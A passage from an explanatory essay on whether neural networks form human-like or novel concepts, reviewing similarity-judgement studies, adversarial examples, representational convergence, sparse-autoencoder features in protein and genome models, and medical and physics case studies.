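where k is a constant of physics. They are equal when T₂ ÷ T₁ is 2 to the power of 2/3, or about 1.59, which means heating the gases from 27 °C to about 203 °C. An entropy detector should respond equally to both changes. A direction that happened to combine a signal for heat with one for mixing would have no reason to.

Everyday cases allow similar tests. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes a neuron that responds to erotic stories and cooking instructions. These could be two unrelated concepts or two examples of physical pleasure. The author also noticed that the two seemed to connect through the word "cream". Testing the neuron on a description of a massage, a recipe for boiled rice and the label on a tub of face cream would help decide between these readings.

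The entropy example also shows that being able to describe a part of a network is different from already having its concept. Before Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy in the 1860s, an entropy detector would have represented a non-human concept in Freiesleben's sense, because nobody used the concept yet, even though people could have learned it.

The 2026 neuron studies mostly test whether someone can describe a neuron after examining it. Qwen's Titanic neuron matches a concept that people already had, and that the model almost certainly learned from their writing. The V-shape neuron groups pictures by a familiar concept, but people would normally keep those pictures apart. The feature for "coff" and the neuron for "John" are easy to describe, but few people had any reason to group coffee with coffins, or a hacking tool with an evangelist. All of these could count as having one job, so the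 90% estimate doesn't measure how many neurons match concepts that people already use.

Even a successful description may not give people a new concept. In the tests by Tigges and colleagues, AI models both wrote the descriptions and used them to predict activations. The results show that short English descriptions contain useful information about neurons, but to gain a concept from one, a person would also need to be able to apply it to new cases.

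## Comparing what people and networks treat as alike

Researchers can test whether someone has a concept by seeing how they sort new things, without asking them to describe it. People often judge two things to be alike without being able to say why, and psychologists have long used such judgements to study concepts. Researchers can test a network on the same comparisons, or infer the results from its activations, without having to interpret individual neurons. If Watanabe was right that similarity depends on which properties count, a person and a network that group many things in the same way probably give weight to similar properties.

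### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object can change which two seem most alike. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

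Researchers can turn many such choices into a map of similarity. They give each object a score on several unnamed dimensions, and a computer adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. To compare two objects, one multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results. Suppose the dimensions turn out to be food and drink. A tomato scores 1 and 0, milk and wine both score 1 and 1, and a table scores 0 and 0:

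milk and wine: (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 2

tomato and milk: (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1

The tomato is the odd one out in a group with milk and wine. If a table replaces the wine, the table becomes the odd one out because it scores 0 with both the tomato and the milk. Researchers name each dimension only afterwards, by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues compared people with two AI models in this way. People made 4.7 million choices among photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. The team collected the same number from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which was given photographs, and from GPT-3.5, which could not process images and was given a name and short description of each object. They summarised each set of choices with 66 dimensions.

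| | People | Gemini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the map predicts (%) | 64.1 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers (%) | 67.2 | 73.8 | 65.1 |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 62 | 57 | 60 |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | – | 42 | 31 |

The first row measures how well each map predicts the choices it came from, not how often the models agree with people. Guessing would score 33.3%.

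All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only the human map had dimensions for red, white and black. The models also made some finer distinctions, such as GPT-3.5's separate dimensions for livestock and wild animals. GPT-3.5 may have lacked colour dimensions partly because the descriptions it was given included little about how the objects looked. Gemini was given the photographs, so this doesn't explain why it also had no dimension for red or black.

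A model's answers can also look more human than its activations do. Similarities implied by the choices of Qwen2-VL, an open model, correlated with people's at 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement), while similarities calculated from its activations correlated at only 0.42. Those activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so the language part may account for much of the resemblance between its choices and people's.

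Du and colleagues suggest that the models and people have converged. An explanation at least as good is that the models inherited the resemblance from people. Both models learned from human writing, and GPT-3.5's descriptions came from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, which often state an object's category. The resemblance is weaker for things that people rarely put into words. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a study of how materials look, GPT-4o agreed with people on only 47% of triplets.

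### Looks and meanings

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an image classifier that learned only from photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. VGG-16 cannot answer questions, so for each triplet of pictures, the team counted as its choice the two with the most similar activations just before its output. From 20 million of these choices, they built a map with 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for the map built from human choices.

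Similarities in the two maps correlated at 0.55. Raters who did not know which map a dimension came from judged whether it was about meaning, such as *food*, or appearance, such as *round* or *green*. The human map's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's map had many more dimensions for appearance or a mixture of both. Four other networks had the same bias. It was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

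Even the dimensions that seemed to match did not match exactly. One VGG-16 dimension looked like *animal*, but it gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Computer-generated pictures designed to maximise the network's dimensions had seemed to confirm the names given to them. Researchers found the mistake only when they looked beyond the strongest examples, as with the "coffee" feature that responded to coffins.

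Asking people about similarity encourages them to think about what things are for, so these results do not show that people recognise objects by meaning and networks by appearance. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people also rely mainly on visual cues when they are recognising objects rather than comparing them.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to remove the mismatch. They first adjusted a large vision model to predict human odd-one-out choices. It reached 61.7% accuracy, against a ceiling of about 66.7% set by how often people agree. They then used this model to judge triplets from a much larger collection of pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce its judgements. Finally, they tested the networks on new human choices of three kinds:

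| Kind of triplet | Networks before (%) | Networks after (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Three things from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two things from one class, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The networks could score higher than the level of agreement among people because the test compared them with the majority's answer, and individuals often differ from the majority. Before the extra training, the networks were worst at relating broadly different things, and one did hardly better than chance. That network placed lizards near plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, but after the training it placed them near other animals. The networks' uncertainty also came to track how long people took to decide.

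This directly demonstrates inheritance, because adding human judgements changed how the networks organised pictures. In 32 of 40 tests, the changes also made the networks better at classifying pictures after seeing one labelled example of each class. However, people had defined most of the classes in those tests, which gave a more human organisation a built-in advantage. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the task itself favours human categories.

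Learning from language did not have the same effect as the extra training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision networks had before that training.

### Robins and penguins

In the 1970s, Rosch and other psychologists ran studies in which people rated how typical items were of a category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used three of those studies, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 language models.

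The researchers grouped the models' vectors for the items into as many clusters as people had categories, then measured how well the two groupings matched. A score of 0 is the match expected by chance, and 1 is a perfect match. The models scored about 0.45 with their initial vectors and about 0.55 with those from their best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times larger.

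The team tested typicality by measuring, for example, whether the vector for "bird" was closer to the vector for "robin" than to the vector for "penguin". For most models, closeness correlated only weakly with human ratings (below 0.2). Among the language models the team highlights, BERT had the highest correlation, at 0.38.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models miss the internal structure of human categories. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that distances between the models' vectors do not reflect that structure. The main results use the vectors a model starts from, before it has processed anything. The correlations between distance and typicality were even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best, but a model could store typicality in some other form, as Othello-GPT stored the board as "mine" and "theirs". The team also did not ask the models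 which birds are typical.

They also argue that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds the information needed to keep categories apart to the spread of items around the centre of each category:

cost = information + average squared distance from the centre

The models' clusters scored better than human categories. But the clustering method works by reducing the squared distances used in the score, so its clusters would probably have scored better whatever the models had learned.

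The broad match between models and people could easily come from text. *LECAT* (2026) reports that what models learn about categories depends on the make-up of their training text, not just on how often something appears in it. In larger models, learning improved when a category and a property appeared together more often than chance would predict. If models inherit the match from text, that would also explain a gap that Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found across about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models with no experience of sensing or moving matched human ratings on other features of concepts, but not on those that involve sensing and moving.

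### Cats labelled as deer

Altered pictures can also reveal differences between people and networks that similarity judgements miss. In one well-known case, researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified the result as a gibbon. Such pictures, called adversarial examples, are easy to make because the calculus used to train a network can also find the pixel changes that increase its error.

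Ilyas and colleagues used an experiment to support their 2019 claim that these faint patterns contain real information. They took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly until a trained network put it in a different class, then changed its label to match. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a network with normal training.

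In a stricter version, the researchers relabeled every class as the next one on the list, so that all the cats became "deer" and all the deer "dogs". Anything a person could see in the pictures would lead to the wrong answer. The new network was still right 44% of the time. It must have learned from patterns that people do not notice, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

This is stronger evidence of non-human features than a surprising move in Go, because the team separated the patterns from everything people would use and showed that these patterns predict the class. An altered picture that fools one network often fools others, so networks may be learning the same distinctions, ones that people don't make. However, the networks usually learn from similar photographs, and a pattern common in those photographs might not exist elsewhere.

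The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that it is too early to say whether these features are real regularities that people have missed or artefacts of how a network processes its input. An artefact can still be informative. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is not part of the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the Sun was. Finding the same pattern with different cameras and in networks of different design would favour a real regularity, because an artefact should change with the equipment or the network.

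Freiesleben adds that adversarial examples also show that networks fail to rank features by importance. A panda's shape should determine how it is classified, even if its fur has a gibbon-like texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured how people and networks rank shape and texture, using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two, they named the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the figure was 22%.

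The preference for texture was easy to change. When the team trained the same network on pictures repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture a poor guide, it chose shape 81% of the time. In 2023 a Google team reported 87% for a very large vision network, and another found that a classifier made from the image generator Imagen chose shape 99% of the time. A preference for texture also doesn't show that networks lack concepts of shape, since VGG-16's map had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped things.

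Newer networks can still differ from people in what they ignore. Two pictures are metamers for a network if they differ but produce the same activations in one of its layers. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers by adjusting noise until a network's activations nearly matched those for a natural picture. People usually could not recognise the metamers made from late layers, even though the network classified them correctly. Other networks generally failed to recognise them too, which is evidence against convergence as well as human likeness. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

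*MAME*, a study that adapts metamers using people's responses, reports that people and networks agree more in later processing than in early processing. The first layer of ResNet-50 covers patches of only 7 by 7 pixels and misses coarse patterns. So the edge detectors in early layers, which look like the best candidate for convergence, may match human vision less closely than they appear to.

### Neighbours in common

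Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that networks nevertheless represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when their designs, tasks and types of data differ. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of one reality, so good models of either should recover the same structure. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Huh and colleagues tried to measure the convergence in existing models.

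They compared which items each model places close together. For example, we could give a vision model pictures and a language model their captions, then find each item's two nearest neighbours:

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, rug | dog, mouse | 1/2 |
| Bus | lorry, train | lorry, train | 1 |
| Lemon | tennis ball, egg | lime, orange | 0 |

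The average is (0.5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5. The models do not need to have the same number of neurons, because the measure compares only lists of neighbours.

Huh and colleagues took about 1,000 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Random lists would score about 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, so the agreement was far above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether to regard it as strong or weak.

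The trend also depends on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that the link between performance and similarity appeared only when Huh's team compared neighbours. It was very weak with a measure called CKA, which accounts for all the distances between items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways such measures can mislead. Networks with more neurons per layer can get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair is more likely to score well by chance. After correcting for both effects, the study found little evidence that networks converge on the same overall arrangement, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

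Two networks might both place cats near dogs and buses near lorries, but differ in how they relate animals to vehicles. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared vision networks with people. The networks captured similarities among closely related things, such as breeds of dog, much better than those between more distant things, such as a dog and a fish.

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that the local agreement arises because each item has a small set of attributes, which different networks store as directions but weight differently. Items that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every good network, even if the larger distances varied. The researchers found that networks often agreed more closely when compared using features from sparse autoencoders instead of the original activations. This gives some support to the idea of shared features, but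 the result may partly reflect assumptions built into the autoencoders.

### Agreement without a shared source

We cannot tell from Huh's measurements how much of the agreement comes from the world. People took the photographs, chose which to publish and wrote captions about what interested them. A vision model and a language model might both put cats near dogs because the animals are alike, or because people photograph and write about pets in similar ways.

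Muttenthaler and colleagues inadvertently showed how strongly a shared human source can influence networks. Their vision networks organised pictures quite differently from each other at first, but became much more alike after training on the same simulated human judgements. Someone who examined only the finished networks could have mistaken this agreement for independent convergence.

The effect of word frequency does not settle the question either. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and models designed to compare texts agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly as

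1 ÷ √frequency

so a word that is four times as common would have about half the error. This is what we would expect if each model were estimating the same pattern from a limited sample. But the pattern could be a fact about the world or a fact about how people write.

Better evidence comes from varying the data. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that they share a set of dimensions, which also best matched activity in people's brains. Brains do not learn from labelled web pictures, so this is stronger evidence of convergence than similarity between two language models would be. The shared part may be small, however, since fewer than ten dimensions from each network preserved most of its similarity to the brain. The training collections could also all reflect the habits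 of the people who take and select photographs.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two vision networks without captions or labels, one on photographs that people posted online and the other on video from unattended cameras. Both networks should have the same design and amount of data. The researchers would then compare each with a language model, using new scenes that nobody chose for being interesting. If the agreement comes from the world, both vision networks should match the language model about equally well. If it comes from human choices, the network trained on posted photographs should match it much better.

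In 2020 Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake did part of this experiment. They trained networks on unlabelled video from head cameras worn by young children. Simple classifiers could then identify many everyday objects from the networks' activations, so the networks did not need carefully framed photographs to form useful distinctions. But a child's home is full of objects that people designed to be easy to tell apart, and the study did not compare which things the networks and a language model represent as similar.

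Researchers could also vary the human source, for example by training language models on Russian and on English text, whose words for blue differ, and comparing each model with the same label-free vision network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends examining what models can do with their representations in a task. Two networks may have the same list of neighbours for a lemon but use it to predict different things.

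## Networks trained on data people cannot read

Biological data contain far less human description than captioned photographs or web pages. Biologists write a protein's amino acids as a string of letters, which for insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA. Evolution produced the order of the letters, and few people could tell what a protein does by reading them.

Protein language models learn only from amino acid sequences, written as strings of letters. For example, ESM-2, a widely used family of models, learns by filling in about 15% of the letters, which are hidden during training. If part of ESM-2 tracks where proteins bind zinc, it cannot have copied this from labels, because it never received any. However, people chose which organisms to sequence and wrote the databases that researchers use to decide whether a feature matches a known concept.

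### Matching features with annotations

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small, six-layer version of ESM-2. In each layer, the model represents an amino acid by 320 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrote these as 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts mark known parts of proteins. Some annotations mark a single binding site, and others a whole domain, a long stretch that folds as a unit.

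Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that carry the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated stretches in which the feature is active at least once. The matching score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A match required an F1 above 0.5 in one set of 25,000 proteins and again in a second set.

Scores change a lot when recall counts stretches of a protein, such as domains, instead of single amino acids. One feature responds to two positions in a domain called tyrosine recombinase, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in all 45 of these domains in the test set and nowhere else. Its recall and F1 are both 1 when recall is counted by domain, but they would be 0.011 and about 0.02 if it were counted by amino acid. Counting by domain seems fairer, but it also lets a feature match a domain when the feature tracks only a small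 piece of it.

| | Matches in the best layer | Different annotations matched |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Features from a model with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The last row is an important control because autoencoders can find interpretable-looking features even in untrained language models. The shuffled model had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are already present in the input, but none for the biological concepts. The matches to those concepts must therefore come from something ESM-2 learned.

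The gap between features and neurons is less impressive than it looks, partly because there were 32 times as many features. The match rate was about 25% for features and 14% for neurons. In addition, the "neurons" were entries in each layer's output vector, a choice that Arora's team later criticised in studies of language models.

Simon and Zou also tested whether some features affect the model's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. Increasing their activation at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that responded to any glycine did not have this effect. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* links features to laboratory results. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced an annotated feature at more positions.

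### The features that match nothing

Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features match a Swiss-Prot label. An unmatched feature could be a discovery, an artifact of the autoencoder, or something biologists know well but have not entered in the database.

Some are clearly gaps in the database. One feature marks a single amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it lacked the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein. A different feature responds to a spiral built from repeats of six amino acids, a known shape that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Such gaps are common. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025.

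Other features may point to something new. One suggests binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes for which Swiss-Prot lists none, but Simon and Zou say this needs further validation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that some features matched known reasons why nanobodies, which are small antibodies, withstand heat, while others picked out amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The unconfirmed features are good candidates for laboratory tests, but until they are tested we can't distinguish them from noise.

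Simon and Zou also had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between the predicted and real activations was 0.72. But Claude also received the database's information about each new protein, so the result does not show how well people could understand the features without that database.

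### How lenient the test is

Studies from 2026 report very different match rates, mostly because they define a match differently. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee studied the same small version of ESM-2 in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026). They counted a feature as annotated if some description predicted its activity better than chance. InterPro's labels for whole proteins met this standard for about 56% of features, and descriptions of the protein's local shape met it for 84% to 94%, depending on the layer.

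As Setlur and colleagues point out, predictions can beat chance and still be poor. Their geometric method also trains a classifier on 44 measurements, including how sharply the chain bends and which amino acids are nearby. The classifier could find a combination of measurements that predicts a feature but that no biologist has a concept for, much as a probe can learn a task itself. The shapes came from AlphaFold's predictions, so any systematic errors in those could affect the matches. More convincingly, removing features linked to a shape changed the model's predictions of which amino acids touch, in the direction expected for that shape.

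*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a newer protein model, all of which GPT-5 had described. The largest groups were structural motifs (3,096) and binding sites for small molecules (2,984). But a language model asked for a description usually gives one, so we can learn little from the 100% coverage about how many features match a known concept.

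*RumiFold* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, using a language model that learned to fold proteins. It labelled 13.7% of the model's features with Swiss-Prot annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* also lists protein family among the properties that features most often encode. This agreement with biologists is partly to be expected, because biologists define families largely by similarity of sequence, and these models learn from sequences.

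*RumiFold* also provides evidence of inheritance. The protein model that supplies RumiFold's input had a dedicated feature for seven of 69 annotated kinds of active site, the part of an enzyme where it catalyzes reactions. RumiFold itself had dedicated features for 13, and for 19 after training on the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that biologists wrote to describe what genes and proteins do. Training on human labels therefore seems to have added some human concepts to a model that already had others.

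Matching a model's features to known groups of genes is also easier than finding out how the genes interact. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. About 52% of its features were associated with at least one entry across five databases, but the study found little sign of how genes control each other. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) warns that features in genome models often capture only part of a signal or combine several signals.

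Biohub (2026) is the research organisation that released the model that GPT-5 described. It trained the model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and used the model's representations to build an atlas. Biohub says the atlas shows connections missing from existing databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes in distant branches of life. If independent evidence confirms these links, they would be discoveries about proteins, but biologists already had the concept of an evolutionary link.

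### Genes without annotations

Evo 2 learned from DNA, which has four letters, compared with about twenty for proteins. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion letters from all domains of life. It learned to predict the next letter without labels showing where the genes were.

Even so, Evo 2 rates changes to a gene's start signal as especially unlikely. Its predictions also reflect that cells read genes three letters at a time. In most species, the triplets TAA, TAG and TGA all end a gene, but only TGA does in the ciliates (single-celled organisms) that the team tested. Evo 2's predictions reflected this exception when it was given 4,000 to 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA. Molecular biologists worked out these rules through experiments, and Evo 2 learned them from sequences alone, which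 is strong evidence of convergence, at least in its predictions.

Brixi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model, then searched for features that were more active where known biological concepts applied. They found features for protein-coding regions, two shapes that proteins fold into, introns (the stretches that cells cut out of a gene's RNA copy), and the boundaries between introns and the exons that remain. The exon and intron features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is a fairly modest test, since mammoth genes are laid out much like those of other mammals.

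The search starts from known concepts, so it cannot show what share of the features match none of them. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, tested 55 concepts from the human genome. For 42 of these concepts, features were easier to interpret than the model's raw activations, and 26 of the 42 had an F1 above 0.7. The results also depended on which species' DNA the researchers used to train the autoencoder.

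The abstract of the Evo 2 preprint says that the model "autonomously learns" biological features. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, says that the model learns representations associated with those features. The second wording fits the evidence better, because a search for internal features that are active in the right places mainly tests whether they coincide with the biological ones.

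No one gave Evo 2 labels for introns, but people still influenced what it could learn. The team gave extra weight to DNA around genes, and left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms so that the model would learn little about them. The trained model's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

### A feature for viral DNA

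One of Evo 2's features seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. It stayed active even when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, which should destroy any viral sequence. They conclude that the model associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral DNA. But the feature might also respond partly to the spacers' position between repeated sequences, in which case "prophage" is an incomplete description.

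*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested Evo 2's prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active mainly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature contains useful information about prophages, but it matches them less closely than its label suggests.

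Lindsey and colleagues also followed up possible discoveries. Two or more genome models flagged 305 regions as viral that the published annotations did not list. The team reviewed each one by hand:

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other DNA that moves between genomes | 47 |
| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

The 22 likely viruses suggest that the annotations are incomplete. The team thinks most of the other regions are real mobile DNA that resembles viruses, so a model could be detecting a broader category than *prophage*. Trusting either the database or the models alone would have meant counting all 305 regions the same way, as mistakes or as new viruses.

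### Sex in the eye and race in the chest

Medical images differ because people have already labeled them with the category, and the network only has to find a sign of it. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs revealed a person's sex.

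Maps of influential pixels highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (at the centre of vision), which are most of what a doctor would look at anyway. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues found that another network identified sex correctly for about 85% of healthy eyes, but only 69% of eyes with disease affecting the fovea, the centre of the macula. This suggests that the fovea matters, but doesn't show which of its features differ between the sexes.

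In 2023, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues used maps from their own network to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up in a new set of photographs, and five of those held up in another. In the photographs of men, the visible blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. The team then taught these signs to 26 eye doctors. The doctors had done no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's, and they improved markedly after the training.

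So people could learn to see something that had first shown up in a network. The signs used familiar concepts, such as the length of a vessel, and only their link with sex was new. The tests compared men's eyes with women's, so they show that the differences are real, but not how much the network relied on them.

How networks detect race in X-rays has been much harder to explain. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, with scores between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same ranking measure. Radiologists cannot do this. The team tested several obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with a score of 0.61. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that people could not recognise them as X-rays.

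William Lotter found in 2024 that the networks' predictions depended partly on how staff had taken and processed the X-rays, including the view and the contrast. If hospitals tend to image some groups of patients differently, a network can learn the difference without detecting anything about their bodies. Race is also a social category that patients or staff record, so the label itself contains human judgement. These findings do not identify a bodily sign that radiologists could look for, or show whether one exists.

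### A possible marker for Alzheimer's disease

In 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for medicine, reported finding a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease by examining a network. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes their study of Pleiades, a Prima Mente model trained on human DNA and the methyl groups attached to it. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier built on Pleiades uses these fragments to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

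The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate which features mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to patterns of methyl groups, and fragment length was better known as a possible sign of cancer.

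They then tried to do without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They tested a simple formula based on these measures on 25 people from a separate study, along with formulas based on other signs:

| Basis of the formula | Score | 95% confidence interval |
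|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methyl groups | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The intervals overlap so much that a sample of 25 people is too small to show that fragment length is better than the other signs. The full formula scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general. But that result could also occur if the formula were detecting a difference in how staff handled the Alzheimer's samples. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, and says that validation in larger groups is under way.

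The proposed marker is easy to understand because fragment length is a simple measurement. As with the eyes, examining a network suggested a new connection between concepts people already had. People also supplied the diagnoses and chose regions of the genome that behave differently in cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.

### Would physicists recognise a new concept?

In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* (2025), the philosophers Boge and de Regt ask what would happen if a network formed a concept that scientists lacked. For the sake of argument, they set aside Boge's view that networks have only functional proxies for concepts. They start with evidence that networks can acquire known concepts unaided, including Baldi's finding that giving a deep network the masses that physicists calculate hardly helped it.

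They find a 2018 experiment by Spencer Chang and colleagues even more impressive. A network had learned to identify a hypothetical heavy particle from low-level data about simulated collisions. When physicists plot the collisions by mass, such a particle appears as a bump. Chang's team removed the bump by giving each collision a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ number of collisions with about the same mass

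After weighting, a group of 900 collisions with masses near the bump has a total weight of 1, as does a group of 100 with masses in another range. This removes the information about mass. The network could then no longer find the particle, so it had been relying on that information, although nobody had told it about mass. This test goes beyond Baldi's comparison of selected collisions, but it still tests the data rather than the network's internal parts, so it does not show where or how the network represented mass.

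The experiment also shows why a new concept would be hard to spot. Chang's team could remove mass only because they already knew how to calculate it. Boge and de Regt point out that the plots of other quantities changed so subtly that someone without the concept might not notice anything missing. The pendulum experiment with SciNet had the same problem.

A useful concept might not look like one to us. Boge and de Regt illustrate this with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. The word seems artificial to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". W. V. O. Quine suggested that evolution made some properties stand out to people as natural. Cameron Buckner adds that even Quine would probably accept unnatural properties if science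 made more progress by following them. These arguments show that strangeness is a poor reason to dismiss a concept, but they don't show that particle physics needs such concepts.

Looking for surprising events does not avoid the problem. Marco Farina and colleagues trained an autoencoder on images of ordinary jets, and it picked out jets from top quarks as unusual. When Thorben Finke and colleagues trained one on top-quark jets instead, it did worse than chance at picking out ordinary jets. Top-quark jets have more structure, so both results probably arose because simple images are easier to reconstruct. CMS's anomaly triggers have a similar bias towards crowded events. Boge and de Regt conclude that making such methods reliable requires some theoretical expectation of what the anomaly will look like.

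Understanding a phenomenon takes more than recognising a concept. On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that they can foresee its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who understands mass expects a new particle to produce a bump in the mass plot before anyone draws it. If a network used a quantity with no name, physicists could rely on its predictions for years without being able to foresee that quantity's consequences in this way.

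## Concepts with no human word, and attempts to teach them to people

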